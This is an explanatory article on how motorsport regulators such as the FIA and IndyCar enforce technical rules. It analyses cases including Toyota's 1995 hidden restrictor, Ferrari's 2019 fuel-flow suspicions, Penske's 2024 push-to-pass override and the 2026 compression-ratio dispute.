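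### Alone and unaided

The FIA never found a comparable way to enforce a ban on radio conversations between teams and drivers. Its technical rules for 2000 already required a driver to drive "alone and unaided", and in early 2003 it cited that phrase to ban the conversations altogether, according to Autosport's *Radical reduction in F1 technology*. Autosport reported that the FIA soon relented and settled for the open radio channel that teams still use. Officials could hear every word, so they avoided the problem of hidden evidence that had undone the ban on traction control.

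Engineers came to use the radio for detailed coaching, such as telling a driver in which corners he was losing time to his team-mate. The FIA banned advice on driving technique in September 2014. For 2016 it tightened the rule, allowing engineers to send only the kinds of message on an approved list. They could warn of a critical fault, damage or a hazard on the track, and call the driver into the pits. They could also tell him to select certain default settings when a sensor or similar part had failed, but they could not help him get more speed out of the car.

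The complex controls of modern cars made this rule awkward. At the European Grand Prix in Baku that June, Lewis Hamilton's Mercedes was in the wrong engine setting, and his engineers were not allowed to tell him which switch to change. He spent lap after lap searching through the controls on his steering wheel at very high speed, and complained that this was dangerous. The rule was meant to protect driving skill, but it had ended up testing how well a driver remembered his car's menus. A defender of the rule could reply that a driver ought to know his own car, or that Mercedes ought to have built a simpler one.

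At the British Grand Prix on 10 July, Hamilton's team-mate Nico Rosberg was running second when his gearbox began to stick in seventh gear, a few laps from the end. His engineer told him to select a default setting and to avoid seventh gear. Rosberg asked whether that meant shifting through it, and the engineer said yes. The stewards ruled that the team was allowed to give some of these instructions but had then gone further than the FIA permitted. They added ten seconds to his time, which dropped him to third.

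It is hard to say where the permitted part of that conversation ended. A gearbox that fails at speed can put a car off the road, so advice to avoid a gear may prevent an accident, but the same advice also saved second place. To separate safety from performance, the stewards had to judge how serious the fault was and why the engineer mentioned it, and he may have had both aims. The penalty was also a weak deterrent. Rosberg lost three points to it, but would have lost eighteen to a broken gearbox, so any team in that position would do well to give the advice and accept the ten-second penalty.

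The FIA saw this and responded. By the Hungarian Grand Prix two weeks later, a team that advised its driver about a fault also had to call him into the pits, which would lose him far more time than most advice could save. In principle, a team would then send the message only if it thought the danger was real. In that race Jenson Button's brake pedal began to sink to the floor, McLaren told him how to deal with it, and the stewards made him drive through the pit lane as a penalty. Button was astonished that failing brakes did not count as a safety matter. Whether or not the penalty was right, the rule gave teams a reason to hesitate before talking to a driver about his brakes.

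On 28 July, less than three weeks after Rosberg's penalty, the FIA dropped nearly all the restrictions at the request of the teams and the company that held the sport's commercial rights. It kept them for the formation lap, the slow lap before the start, when an engineer could otherwise help the driver set his clutch.

The ban on traction control failed because the FIA could not be sure what was in the teams' computers, and it became enforceable when the FIA took control of the computer. Taking control of the radio did much less for the ban on coaching, because the messages were already public and the disagreement was about their purpose. The FIA could have ended that disagreement only by banning radio communication entirely, as it had proposed in 2003, but that would also have prevented teams from warning drivers about their brakes.

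The FIA eventually found a way around part of the problem without going back to policing radio messages. In 2020 it was concerned that engineers were constantly telling drivers by radio to change engine settings. RaceFans reported that the FIA thought this could breach the "alone and unaided" rule, since the drivers had little control over the changes. The FIA then introduced the single-mode rule for engines, which it could check from the control unit's data and which gave engineers one less reason to instruct their drivers.

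## How have cars passed inspection while breaking the limit in races?

The FIA could trust the control unit after taking it over, but a sealed device enforces a limit only if it receives accurate data and nothing alters its commands. A team that controls the parts around the device can leave it untouched, pass every inspection of it, and still exceed the limit on the track. Toyota did this in the 1995 World Rally Championship by letting air into the engine around a restrictor of the legal size. In 2019, rival Formula 1 teams suspected Ferrari of burning extra fuel between the measurements of an approved meter, though nobody proved it. In 2024, IndyCar, the top American single-seater series, found that Team Penske's cars had a changed setting in their data loggers. The change made a locked engine computer give the drivers extra power when the rules forbade it.

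### Toyota's moving restrictor

A turbocharger forces air into an engine so it can burn more fuel and produce more power. To limit the power of rally cars, the FIA required all of this air to pass through a restrictor, a ring with a hole of fixed size. *Season 1995* reports that the FIA cut the hole's diameter from 38 mm to 34 mm for 1995, which reduced its area by a fifth. Toyota's latest Celica was already bigger and clumsier than its predecessor, and the restrictor left it short of power, according to Goodwood's *The Toyota disqualified from the WRC*.

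Officials can easily measure the hole in a restrictor, but the restrictor limits power only if all the engine's air passes through that hole. The rules therefore required the restrictor to sit within 50 mm of the turbocharger's blades, and officials sealed the turbocharger so that nobody could move the restrictor without breaking a seal.

According to RallySport Magazine, Toyota got round the limit by letting air bypass the restrictor. A hose held by three clips covered the restrictor and joined the turbocharger to the air filter. Mechanics tightened one of the clips with a special tool, which pulled the restrictor outwards by 5 mm. Air could then enter through the gap behind the restrictor, on the engine's side, without passing through its hole. The last clip gripped the restrictor with claws to keep the gap open. The restrictor pressed against a flange that looked like an ordinary locating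 part but worked as a spring. Anyone who wanted to see the restrictor had to take off the hose, and undoing the middle clip released the claws, so the spring pushed the restrictor back to its legal position before they could see it.

Goodwood puts the gain at 25% more air and about 50 horsepower, on an engine that produced a little over 300, but doesn't explain where the figures come from. If the figures are right, Toyota had recovered almost exactly the airflow it lost when the FIA reduced the restrictor from 38 mm to 34 mm, since the larger hole has 25% more area.

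The first evidence came from Rally Australia, where two cars ran side by side on one stage and the Toyota Celicas left the start line visibly faster than the Subarus. Nicky Grist, who co-drove one of the Celicas, later told RallySport Magazine that the team had blundered by using the device on a televised stage where everyone could compare the cars. He thought it might otherwise never have been detected.

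At the Rally of Catalunya in October, Toyota replaced the turbochargers on Didier Auriol's and Juha Kankkunen's cars at a service stop. Officials impounded the old ones, which they had sealed earlier, and inspected them the next day. According to Motor Sport's *Chaos reigns in Spain*, the restrictor holes were the right size but the rings moved. To find this, the inspectors had to check whether the restrictor could move as well as measure its hole. The turbochargers were already off the cars when they found the trick, so Mosley can't have been quite right that after dismantling there was "no way of telling anything irregular had existed".

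The stewards excluded Auriol after the finish; Kankkunen had already crashed out. On 3 November, the World Motor Sport Council removed Toyota Team Europe from the 1995 championship, cancelled its points and suspended it for 12 months. Motor Sport reported that even rival teams disliked the sentence, because only four teams had scored points that year and the championship would now have three. The team's chief engineer, Dieter Bulling, resigned. Mosley said there was nothing to suggest that the drivers or the parent company had known. The ban applied only to the team, and DirtFish's *Inside Toyota's banned 1996 season* notes that privately run Celicas went on competing.

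A year earlier, the FIA had let Benetton keep its race result because the FIA could not show that the team had used its launch control. The FIA had far better evidence against Toyota because it had kept the parts from the rally, and a spring-loaded restrictor that needs a special tool has no innocent explanation.

### Ferrari and the gaps between measurements

In 2019, Formula 1 limited fuel flow to each engine to 100 kg an hour. An ultrasonic meter between the fuel tank and the injectors measured the flow and sent its readings to the standard control unit, where the team and the FIA could see them.

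The meter measured the flow in pulses and recorded nothing in between. If the flow swung rapidly between 98 and 110 kg an hour, and each measurement coincided with a low point, the meter would report a steady 98 while the engine averaged about 104. Engineers call this error aliasing. Motor Sport's *MPH* reports that people in the sport believed Ferrari was exploiting it to exceed the limit for moments at a time. A team doing so would need to know when the meter would take its readings, or have some way of influencing them.

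Several teams had complained that Ferrari's cars had become noticeably faster on the straights, particularly after the summer break, according to DW's *Ferrari under suspicion for alleged engine cheating*. None lodged a formal protest, but Red Bull asked the FIA whether a team could interfere with the meter with a pulsing electrical signal. Formula 1's *TECH TUESDAY* explains that teams often target a rival by asking permission to do what they suspect it of doing. If the FIA refuses, it sends every team a technical directive with its reasons. The FIA issued this directive on the Saturday of the United States Grand Prix in Austin.

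Motorsport Week reported that Ferrari was off the pace in Austin and at the next race, in Brazil. That would be expected if the team had stopped doing something illegal, but two races on different circuits are a small sample, and a team can be slow for many reasons.

According to *F1 fuel legality push intensifies with extra sensor*, the FIA examined three fuel systems after the Brazilian race, reportedly from a Ferrari, a car whose team bought Ferrari engines, and a car with another make of engine. In February 2020, the FIA announced that it had closed its investigation of Ferrari's engine with a private settlement. Autosport's *FIA reaches Ferrari "settlement" after 2019 F1 engine investigation* noted that the FIA had never found Ferrari in breach.

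The seven teams that did not use Ferrari engines strongly objected to the secrecy in a joint statement. The FIA (2020) replied the next day, 5 March, that its investigations had raised suspicions that the engine was "not operating within the limits of the FIA regulations at all times". Ferrari firmly denied this. The FIA was "not fully satisfied", but cited the "material impossibility to provide the unequivocal evidence of a breach". It had therefore chosen an "effective and dissuasive" settlement over long litigation that it might lose, and its disciplinary rules kept the terms confidential.

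Nobody has established that Ferrari exceeded the fuel limit, or how it might have done so. Rivals theorized that it used aliasing or electrical interference. The public does not know what Ferrari agreed to or what the FIA found in the three fuel systems.

Charlie Whiting had also been "not satisfied" with Benetton's car in 1994, but the FIA did not treat its doubts as enough to convict either Benetton or Ferrari. Settling a case one expects to lose can be reasonable, particularly if the alternative is to drop it, but it is hard to see how a secret penalty could be "dissuasive" to anyone except Ferrari. The other teams could not tell whether the punishment was severe or trivial, so they could not judge what penalty they would risk with a similar trick.

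The FIA did not need to prove anything to improve the measurement, however. For 2020, it made teams fit a second meter in line with the first. *How Formula 1 reacted to fuel trickery* says that the new meter took readings at random moments, so no regular pattern in the flow could stay synchronized with them. It also sent the data over an encrypted connection to a recorder that teams could not read, so a team could no longer check whether a trick was working. F1 Insider reports that the FIA kept the meters, assigning one to each car at the start of an event and taking it back at the end. According to RaceFans, the manufacturer, Sentronics, said that exceeding the limit would now be "impossible". Sentronics was praising its own product, so its claim should be discounted, but the design does address the suspected method.

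For 2026, the FIA changed the limit to 3,000 megajoules of fuel energy an hour because Formula 1 switched to sustainable fuels. A team whose fuel holds 40 megajoules per kilogram, for example, may burn 75 kg an hour. The Race's *Another F1 2026 engine loophole shut down by FIA* (2025) reports that a single ultrasonic meter from another company, Allengra, has replaced the two older ones, and that both the teams and the FIA can see its data.

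A team might distort this meter's readings, or change the composition of the fuel passing through it, by heating or cooling the meter. In October 2025 the FIA banned "any intentional heating or chilling" of the meter. By late December it had replaced this with a ban on any equipment or procedure meant to change the meter's temperature. The Race considers the second version broader. It also seems easier to enforce, because an inspector can object to equipment without showing that someone deliberately heated the meter during a race, though the inspector must still decide what the equipment is for. The Race cautions that the change doesn't show that any team was planning such a trick, since teams often report a gap in the rules to stop their rivals from using it.

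### One value in Penske's data loggers

IndyCar gives its drivers a power boost called push-to-pass on road and street circuits. When a driver presses a button on the steering wheel, the turbocharger's pressure rises, the engine may turn 200 rpm faster, and the car gains about 50 horsepower. In 2024, each driver had 150 to 200 seconds of boost per race, depending on the circuit. The series switched the system off for the start and nearly all restarts (when racing resumes after a caution period), then turned it back on for each car as it reached a second timing line near the end of the lap.

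IndyCar teams, like Formula 1 teams, had little access to the engine computer. Pruett (2024), in *How Team Penske took push-to-pass beyond the limit*, explained how the push-to-pass boost was switched on. IndyCar locked the computer before each race weekend. Before the warm-up, a short practice session on race day, technicians from the engine manufacturers loaded a file that made push-to-pass possible and set its time limit. Race control then sent an "on" or "off" signal through beacons around the track to a timing transponder in each car. The transponder passed the signal to the car's data logger, which passed it to the engine computer.

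The logger belonged to the team, and engineers had good reason to reprogram it because they used it to record how the car behaved and to set up the driver's display. IndyCar had encoded the signal from race control and locked the engine computer that received it, but had not locked the logger, which the signal passed through on the way. Rule 14.19.15 required the signal to reach the engine computer "unmodified and uninterrupted", though nothing on the car enforced this.

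Team Penske's managers described the code in their loggers to Pruett (2024), in *The how, what and why of the P2P furor*. On a legal car, a line of code compared the status from the transponder with the number 3. If they matched, the logger sent the engine computer a 1, which allowed the boost. Otherwise it sent a 0. On Penske's three cars, somebody had replaced this formula with a constant 1, so race control's "off" signal no longer had any effect. Nobody had to break a code or a seal, because the locked engine computer was working as IndyCar intended.

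Penske raced with this setting on 10 March 2024 at St Petersburg, Florida, the opening race of the season. Josef Newgarden pressed the button three times when it should have been disabled. At the lap 30 restart, he used it for 3 seconds along the front straight, then for 2.4 seconds into Turn 4, where he overtook Colton Herta. On lap 72 he used it for 3.6 seconds while leading, and won by nearly eight seconds. Scott McLaughlin, who finished third, used it once for 1.9 seconds. Will Power, in the third Penske car, did not use it.

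Nobody reported the problem for six weeks, although, as Pruett pointed out, both IndyCar and Chevrolet had evidence of it. IndyCar received live measurements from the cars, collected the loggers' data after every race, and had cockpit video. Chevrolet, which supplied Penske's engines, downloaded data from the engine computers after each session and could have seen the early rise in boost. Its spokesperson replied that the code was in the team's logger and therefore the team's responsibility. That was true of the code, but Chevrolet did not answer Pruett's question about its data.

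### The accident at Long Beach

IndyCar normally leaves push-to-pass on throughout the warm-up. At Long Beach on 21 April, race control had technical trouble and failed to switch it on for the first ten minutes. During that time the button worked only on Penske's cars, and officials and others watching the data could see Penske's drivers using up seconds of boost.

The fault accidentally created a good test. Unlike Benetton's demonstration in 1994, it came without warning. The system was off when every team expected it to be on, so nothing would have prompted a car with an altered logger to behave differently from usual. IndyCar could have run the same test deliberately by turning off the boost for ten minutes in any warm-up.

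Officials then reviewed the St Petersburg data. On 24 April, three days after the warm-up, IndyCar announced that the team had "manipulated the overtake system". It disqualified Newgarden and McLaughlin from the race and took 10 points from Power. It also fined each of the three entries $25,000 and withheld their prize money. Pato O'Ward of Arrow McLaren became the winner, and Newgarden dropped from first to eleventh in the championship, as IBJ's *IndyCar strips season-opening victory from Newgarden* reported.

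IndyCar could act this fast partly because it did not have to prove intent. Its rules required the team to pass on the signal unmodified, and the team had not done so.

### Mistake or plan?

Tim Cindric, Team Penske's president, blamed the setting on tests of a new hybrid engine at Sebring in August 2023. The engineers set the value to 1 because they needed the button to work all the time for the tests. He told Pruett that somebody later copied the test file, including the 1, into the race cars because this seemed easiest after so many names and data channels had changed. A championship-winning data engineer from the series told Pruett that this could have happened, though he would not have expected it of Penske.

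Other evidence makes the mistake look less routine. RACER (2024) reported that Arrow McLaren, Andretti and Chip Ganassi Racing had also tested the hybrid with push-to-pass permanently available, but that all three kept the test settings out of their 11 race cars. The magazine's sources said most teams used a beacon to send an ordinary "on" signal in testing, without altering the logger's code.

But it would have been a strange plan. The Race's *This is IndyCar's worst-case scenario (with a silver lining)* asked why a team would defeat the controls without telling its drivers, when only they can press the button. Power never used the advantage, and McLaughlin used it for less than two seconds. The team also left evidence in data that IndyCar and Chevrolet routinely collected.

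Copying the wrong file would explain why the button worked, but not why Newgarden pressed it. Some drivers press the button at restarts, when it should be disabled, in case race control has left it on by mistake. Cindric's engineers counted 29 such presses by Newgarden in 2023, compared with 12 by Power and 7 by McLaughlin. This habit could explain his press on the front straight on lap 30, but it less obviously explains his second press, later in the lap, to pass Herta.

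Newgarden gave another explanation at a press conference on 26 April. He said he had believed that IndyCar had changed the rule for 2024 to let everyone use push-to-pass on restarts, according to IndyCar's *Team Penske Drivers React to St. Petersburg Penalties* (2024). McLaughlin and Power said they had not thought so. Newgarden also said that "we convinced ourselves", referring to his car's crew, whose strategist was Cindric. Pruett objected in RACER that Cindric had spoken to him for 45 minutes the day before without mentioning any confusion about the rules, and had described looking for whoever was responsible, which a team that thought it was acting legally would have had no reason to do.

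This casts serious doubt on Newgarden's "we", which implied that others on the team shared his belief, but he may still have held it himself. His use of the button doesn't settle the matter either. He didn't press it on the second of the three restarts, which is odd whether he thought the boost was legal or knew it was a secret advantage. On the published evidence, a careless copy seems more likely than a team-wide conspiracy, and what Newgarden believed remains unknown.

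Penske's internal review found "significant failures in our processes and internal communications". The team suspended Cindric, managing director Ron Ruzewski and two engineers for two races, including the Indianapolis 500, according to IndyCar's *Team Penske Sidelines Four For Indy* (2024).

### Locking the logger

IndyCar sent out a software patch that locked the relevant part of the loggers. *IndyCar leadership explains its handling of Penske P2P scandal* (Pruett, 2024) reports that the series also added the push-to-pass settings to its technical inspections and began checking the loggers' data after each race for illegal use. Jay Frye, the series' president, admitted the original failure, saying "we did not catch it. And that's on us."

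The FIA answered the fuel-flow problem by adding a measurement that the teams could neither predict nor read, whereas IndyCar extended its lock to one more device in the signal's path. Pruett noted that there would be no need to police the loggers if the signal reached the engine computer by some other route. As long as the signal passes through the team's equipment, the lock has to cover every place where someone could change it. The data check compares when the boost was on with when it should have been on, so it can catch a breach even if inspectors have overlooked the part that caused it. Toyota's rivals had made a cruder version of this comparison when they watched the Celicas leave the line.

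### Who inspects the owner's cars?

Roger Penske owned the team, the series and the Indianapolis Motor Speedway, so Frye was investigating his employer's team. Mark Miles, who ran Penske Entertainment, the company that controlled the series, said there was never any question of interference. The penalties support his claim, since Frye took a victory away from the team's leading driver. But IndyCar also reviewed the team's 2023 data by itself, found nothing and declared the matter closed. That conclusion may well have been right, though Pruett argued in RACER that an outside investigator should have examined several years of data, which would have taken the pressure off Frye and made the result easier for rivals to believe.

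The question came up again before qualifying for the 2025 Indianapolis 500, when inspectors found that two Penske cars had an unapproved modification to the rear attenuator, which absorbs energy in a crash. IndyCar fined each entry $100,000 and sent both cars to the back of the grid. Roger Penske dismissed Cindric, Ruzewski and general manager Kyle Moyer, as IndyCar's *Team Penske Parts Company with Three Members of Management* (2025) records. That July, the broadcaster Fox bought a third of Penske Entertainment, but Penske kept majority control, according to Motorsport Week (2025).

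IndyCar (2025) announced in December that a new non-profit company, IndyCar Officiating, would take over race control and technical inspection for 2026, though IndyCar still writes the rulebook. The new company's managing director reports to a three-person board, without oversight from IndyCar or Penske Entertainment. The team owners elected two of the board's members and the FIA appointed the third.

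This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the people inspecting Penske's cars no longer work for Penske. It creates a milder one, because the teams choose most of the board that supervises their inspectors. However, the team owners are rivals, so any one of them would find it hard to get favours that the others would tolerate. The new body has also made its work easier to check. According to IndyCar (2026), it has published a report after each event since June 2026, covering what its inspectors examined, what they found and how serious they judged each breach to be.

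IndyCar itself caused the first large push-to-pass case under the new officials. At Long Beach on 19 April 2026, its software failed to switch the boost off for a restart, and 12 of the 25 drivers used it. The officials punished nobody because the rule said only that the system would be disabled on restarts, which they read as making IndyCar responsible for disabling it, IndyCar (2026) explained that day. IndyCar (2026) reported in May that the failure began when the software sent messages to the cars simultaneously instead of one at a time. This shut down the control system, so the cars never received the "off" signal. If the boost had needed constantly renewed permission to work, the shutdown would have disabled it.

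The episode gave Penske's drivers some belated support, because it showed that drivers commonly pressed the button when it was supposed to be disabled. Fox Sports' *Second Thoughts* (2026) accepted this but did not exonerate them, because Penske's cars had overridden the series' controls in 2024, unlike the cars at Long Beach in 2026.

IndyCar then made competitors responsible for avoiding illegal use of push-to-pass. Under the new rules, any successful use in a prohibited period is an offence "regardless of IndyCar signal status", and electronic data are sufficient proof (Pruett, 2026, *IndyCar cracks down on illegal push-to-pass use*). Alex Palou, who had won at Long Beach and used the boost for 15.1 seconds on the restart, objected that a driver could now be penalised for somebody else's mistake. He was right, but a driver can avoid the penalty by not pressing the button, and under the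 old rule drivers risked nothing by trying it. IndyCar also made the boost legal on restarts, so the opening lap is now the only period when it is off for everyone. Lapped drivers must still not use it when officials order them to let faster cars through.

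## When is a clever design legal, and who decides?

A practical way to tell a loophole from a covert breach is to ask whether the team could still defend the design after telling the inspector everything about it. Toyota's spring-loaded restrictor fails this test, because it worked only while the inspectors did not know about it, and Toyota had no argument left once they had seen it move. A team using a loophole can give the inspector the drawings, say exactly what the part does, and still expect to race it, because the part meets the wording of the rule or passes the official test. If the inspector objects, they will argue about what the rule means.

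The test is whether a team disclosed its design to the inspector, since teams hide legal ideas from rivals too. Red Bull's 2012 engine maps were a loophole by this standard, because the FIA's delegate had seen them and the stewards still let the cars race. If Ferrari timed its fuel flow to evade the meter in 2019, as rivals suspected, that was a covert breach. But disclosure can't show that a loophole is legal, because someone still has to decide what the rule means.

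### Wording and purpose

Officials can judge a design by a rule's wording, asking whether the design does anything the text forbids, or by the rule's purpose, asking whether it defeats what the rule-makers were trying to achieve. If the FIA goes by wording, teams know where they stand before they spend money, but the FIA has to allow designs it never imagined until it can change the text. If it goes by purpose, it doesn't have to allow them, but teams may build a car around an idea and learn only afterwards that it violates a rule's purpose.

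In 2006 Renault lost the use of a device that the FIA had accepted a year earlier. The device was a mass damper, a weight of several kilograms mounted on springs inside the car's nose. When the car bounced over a kerb, the weight moved against the bounce, which steadied the car and kept the tyres pressed evenly on the road. Renault had shown the damper to the FIA in 2005 and designed its next car with it in mind. In July 2006, however, the FIA argued that the damper broke the rule that any part influencing the car's aerodynamics must be fixed and immobile. No air touched the weight, but a steadier car has steadier airflow beneath it. Ordinary suspension springs also move and steady the airflow, so the FIA had to argue that the damper was not part of the suspension. The stewards at the German Grand Prix found the damper legal, but the FIA appealed their decision, and the International Court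 of Appeal banned the device in August. Renault still won both championships.

Three years later the same court followed the wording of the rules. The FIA had rewritten the aerodynamic rules for 2009 to reduce grip and make overtaking easier, partly by restricting the diffuser, the rising section at the back of the floor that speeds up the air under the car and so pulls the car towards the road. Brawn, Toyota and Williams built double diffusers, which fed air through a gap between two levels of the floor into a second channel above the permitted one. The rules forbade holes in the floor's surfaces, but the three teams argued that a gap between two separate surfaces was not a hole in either. Rivals protested at the first race in Australia, but the stewards rejected the protests, and in April the court upheld the design. It clearly worked against the purpose of the new rules, and by the time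 most rivals had redesigned their cars, Brawn's Jenson Button had a championship lead that he never lost. The FIA banned double diffusers for 2011.

Ross Brawn, who had been Benetton's technical director in 1994, said he had warned the other teams in 2008 that the new rules would leave far more grip than intended, and had offered tighter wording. The teams rejected it. He didn't tell them which gap he had in mind, and he had no obligation to, but they might have taken the warning more seriously if he had.

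The 2026 rules give more weight to purpose. The FIA now requires officials to interpret them consistently, treat all teams equally and further the championship's stated objectives. These include sporting fairness, competitive balance and financial stability, but also preserving the "innovation, and engineering challenge of Formula One". An official could cite these objectives for or against almost any clever design, so they are unlikely to make rulings much easier to predict.

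### Asking first

A team can write to the FIA privately to ask whether a design is legal before building it. Under the 2026 rules, the team must describe the interpretation it intends to adopt, with drawings or calculations where they help, and explain how the idea would affect its own performance and the rest of the championship. The FIA must answer in writing with full reasons. It may then circulate its answer to every team without the confidential details, so a team that gets permission for its idea could also alert its rivals to it.

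A private clarification from the FIA binds nobody and is not part of the rules. Technical directives, which tell all teams how the FIA reads a rule or will check it, are not part of the rules either. A directive may explain what a team must do to comply, but it may not add an obligation. The FIA can issue binding documents only for a few purposes, such as urgent safety measures or the correct installation of a particular component. The final decision on what the rules mean belongs to the stewards and, above them, the International Court of Appeal.

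A team with a favourable letter can therefore still lose, as Renault did. A team that disagrees with a directive may in principle ignore it and argue its case before the stewards. Few would want to, because the FIA writes the directives and its delegate also reports cars to the stewards. Rivals can also protest to the stewards if they think a car is illegal, and either side may be able to appeal.

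If the FIA loses the argument or wants to avoid it, it can rewrite the rule, but the World Motor Sport Council has to approve every amendment. Most amendments must first go through committees and a commission on which the teams or engine manufacturers sit. The FIA may skip the committees and commission for safety changes and minor corrections.

Mercedes used this system well in 2020. Its drivers could pull the steering wheel towards them on the straights to change the angle at which the front wheels pointed, which helped control tyre temperature. James Allison, the team's technical director, later said that Mercedes had first shown the FIA a version worked by a separate lever. The FIA had reluctantly agreed that steering on two axes was legal but wanted the whole steering wheel to move, so Mercedes built that instead. The FIA had already written rules banning dual-axis steering from 2021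 when the public first saw it in pre-season testing. Red Bull protested at the season's first race, arguing that the device adjusted the suspension while the car was moving. The stewards decided that it was part of the steering, and Mercedes kept it for the year.

This seems the fairest of these outcomes. The inspector knew about the device in advance, the inventor got a season's advantage, and rivals knew they did not need to spend money copying it for the following year. This outcome depended on Mercedes asking early enough for the FIA to change the next season's rules.

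### A limit and its test

The FIA has never found as clear a solution for flexible wings. A wing that bends backwards at high speed creates less drag on the straights, then returns to its full grip in the corners. The rules ban movable bodywork except for systems they expressly allow, but every material bends a little. The FIA therefore hangs loads on a parked car's wings and measures how far they move.

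Formula 1 teams design wings that are stiff under the FIA's test load but flexible under the forces of a race, which are larger and come from different directions. The FIA has responded by tightening the tests. It doubled the load on front wings in 2010, and in 2021 it added stricter rear-wing tests and had teams put dots on their wings so that cameras could record the movement. It tightened the rear-wing tests again early in the 2025 season. From that year's Spanish Grand Prix, it also cut the permitted bending of the front wing, under a load on both sides, from 15 mm to 10 mm. Many people expected this change to hurt McLaren, but the team finished first and second in that race.

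The rules have long let the FIA add tests for any bodywork it suspects of moving, so teams know that a part that passes today's test may fail next month's. This makes the arrangement workable, but the process never ends, because teams design to each new test and have to pay for new wings whenever the limit changes.

### Sixteen to one

In the winter before the 2026 season, the same problem arose with the engine's compression ratio. This is the volume of a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke, divided by the volume left when the piston is at the top. Each piston in a Formula 1 engine sweeps through about 267 cubic centimetres. If 17.8 cubic centimetres remain above it at the top, the ratio is (267 + 17.8) / 17.8, or 16:1. A higher ratio gets more work from the same fuel, which is especially valuable when the rules also cap the flow of fuel energy.

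The FIA lowered the compression ratio limit for 2026 from 18:1 to 16:1. To get back to 18:1, the space above each piston at the top of its stroke would have to shrink by only 2.1 cubic centimetres, less than half a teaspoon. In a cylinder 80 mm wide, the piston would have to rise about 0.4 mm higher.

The rules specified that officials would measure the compression ratio at ambient temperature, but engines run hot in races, and metal expands with heat. *Political power play in F1* (Sárközi, 2026) described the suspected trick as parts that expand when hot and push the piston higher. A steel part 100 mm long grows by roughly 0.13 mm between 20°C and 130°C. If nothing else changed, that would raise the ratio from 16 to about 16.6. But the surrounding block is usually aluminium, which expands about twice as much and moves the top of the cylinder away from the piston. The ratio therefore normally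 falls as an engine warms up, which is why rivals could not work out how Mercedes had made it rise, according to *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* (Noble, 2026).

Gazzetta.gr's *Η FIA βάζει τέλος στα «τρικ» των κινητήρων Mercedes και Red Bull* (2026), relying on Italian reports, later described a different mechanism, a tiny extra chamber in the cylinder head joined to the main one by a very narrow duct. When the engine is cold, the extra chamber adds to the volume above the piston and keeps the compression ratio legal. When the engine is running, the duct is reportedly blocked, so the extra volume no longer counts. On the figures above, a chamber of 2.1 cubic centimetres would account for the difference between 16:1 and 18:1. Nobody has publicly confirmed either mechanism. Red Bull, which was building its own engines with Ford, reportedly had a different design with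 the same aim.

Mercedes maintained that its engine was fully legal, according to the Associated Press's *There's been a change to F1's engine rules* (2026). *F1 2026 engines*, from the Ferrari fan site Scuderia Fans, reported that Mercedes had shared its combustion chamber work with the FIA. The site is a weak source, but it had no obvious reason to flatter Mercedes. If the report was right, the FIA did not reject the design after learning of it, and Mercedes at worst exploited a loophole.

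During the winter the FIA interpreted its rule literally. It said that the limit and the measurement were both "based on static conditions at room temperature", according to F1GrandPrix's *2026 Engines, Mercedes and Red Bull are "cold turkey"*. On this view an engine that measures 16:1 when cold counts as 16:1, even if its ratio changes later. Rivals could reply that a car must comply at all times, and that the limit is meant to control how the engine behaves on the track. GPblog's *Why the FIA has itself to blame for the 2026 engine loophole* (2025) found that an earlier version of the rule had left far less room for interpretation, so the FIA was partly responsible for the dispute.

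Mercedes and its rivals also disagreed about how much the trick helped, and both had reasons to exaggerate. Noble reported that rivals put the gain at up to 13 horsepower, or 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap. Toto Wolff, who runs the Mercedes team, thought it was a couple of horsepower at best.

### The compromise of February

Ferrari, Audi and Honda pressed for a test on a hot engine. The FIA first proposed adding one from 1 August, with the engine at 130°C. On 28 February, about a week before the season's first race, it instead announced that officials would measure only cold engines until 31 May. From 1 June to the end of 2026, engines would have to meet the limit both cold and at 130°C, and from 2027 only when hot.

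The FIA also wrote the rule's purpose into its text. From 1 June the rules prohibited any component or arrangement that "is designed or functions" to push the ratio above 16:1 in a running engine, as Coch (2026) reported in *FIA closes compression ratio loophole with F1 2026 rule change*. An engine could now pass both measurements and still be illegal. Because the wording includes "functions", an inspector need not prove what the designers intended, but must find out what the engine does while it is running. Each manufacturer defines its own procedure for showing compliance, subject to the FIA's instructions and approval.

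The new text protected Mercedes as well. Before February, a rival could have protested and asked the stewards to interpret the limit according to its purpose. Once the rules expressly required measurement only on cold engines until the end of May, such a protest had little chance. Changing an engine at that point would also have been difficult, because manufacturers had to submit their designs for formal approval by 1 March.

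Dropping the cold test for 2027 helps the rivals. An ordinary engine that measures 16:1 cold falls below that ratio as it warms up, so its makers lose performance that the rules allow. With only a hot test, they can start above 16:1 and reach the limit at racing temperature. Coch suggested that the change merely reversed the loophole, since an engine could then exceed 16:1 when cold, but that is harmless if the aim is to limit engines in a race.

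Several reports said that the manufacturers had backed the compromise unanimously. According to the FIA (2026), the World Motor Sport Council unanimously approved all the amendments, but the manufacturers unanimously approved only "some aspects" of them, which the FIA did not identify. Because the package covered other subjects too, the statement alone doesn't prove that Mercedes voted for the new test, though Wolff's comments make it likely. In *Mercedes faces F1 engine loophole ban for Monaco GP* (2026), he explained that the change made no difference to his team, that it wanted to be a good citizen of the sport, and that "We then changed opinion." Sárközi gave the less flattering reason that the Mercedes engine already passed the tests due in June. The two explanations are compatible, since a manufacturer whose engine already passed had little to lose by supporting the change.

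### What happened after 1 June

Seven races were due before the hot test, according to reports in February, but only five took place, and Mercedes won them all. On 7 June its driver Kimi Antonelli won in Monaco, the first race under the new test. Engine power matters less at the slow Monaco circuit than at any other, so that win was little evidence of the test's effect. By the summer break Mercedes had won eight of 11 races, according to RacingNews365 (2026), so it had won three of the six since the change.

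The Mercedes team's results appear to have declined, but they don't include those of McLaren, which uses Mercedes engines and won one of the other three races. Cars with Mercedes engines had therefore won four of the six, and Ferrari had won the other two. Rivals had also been improving their cars, as teams do in the first year of new rules. TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) reviewed the accusations after Antonelli won the title in the autumn and rightly concluded that comparing results before and after June could not establish the cause.

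A better clue came from the FIA's assessment of the engines over the first five races, before any hot test. The FIA uses these assessments to give extra development opportunities to manufacturers that have fallen behind. Waterworth (2026) reported in *Mercedes, Ferrari poised for surprise F1 engine free-kick* that the FIA rated Red Bull Ford's engine the benchmark and that Mercedes qualified for an upgrade. This is evidence against the idea that Mercedes owed its five victories to a far stronger engine. The trick may still have helped, because Mercedes's engine might have been even weaker without it, and because Red Bull was under suspicion too.

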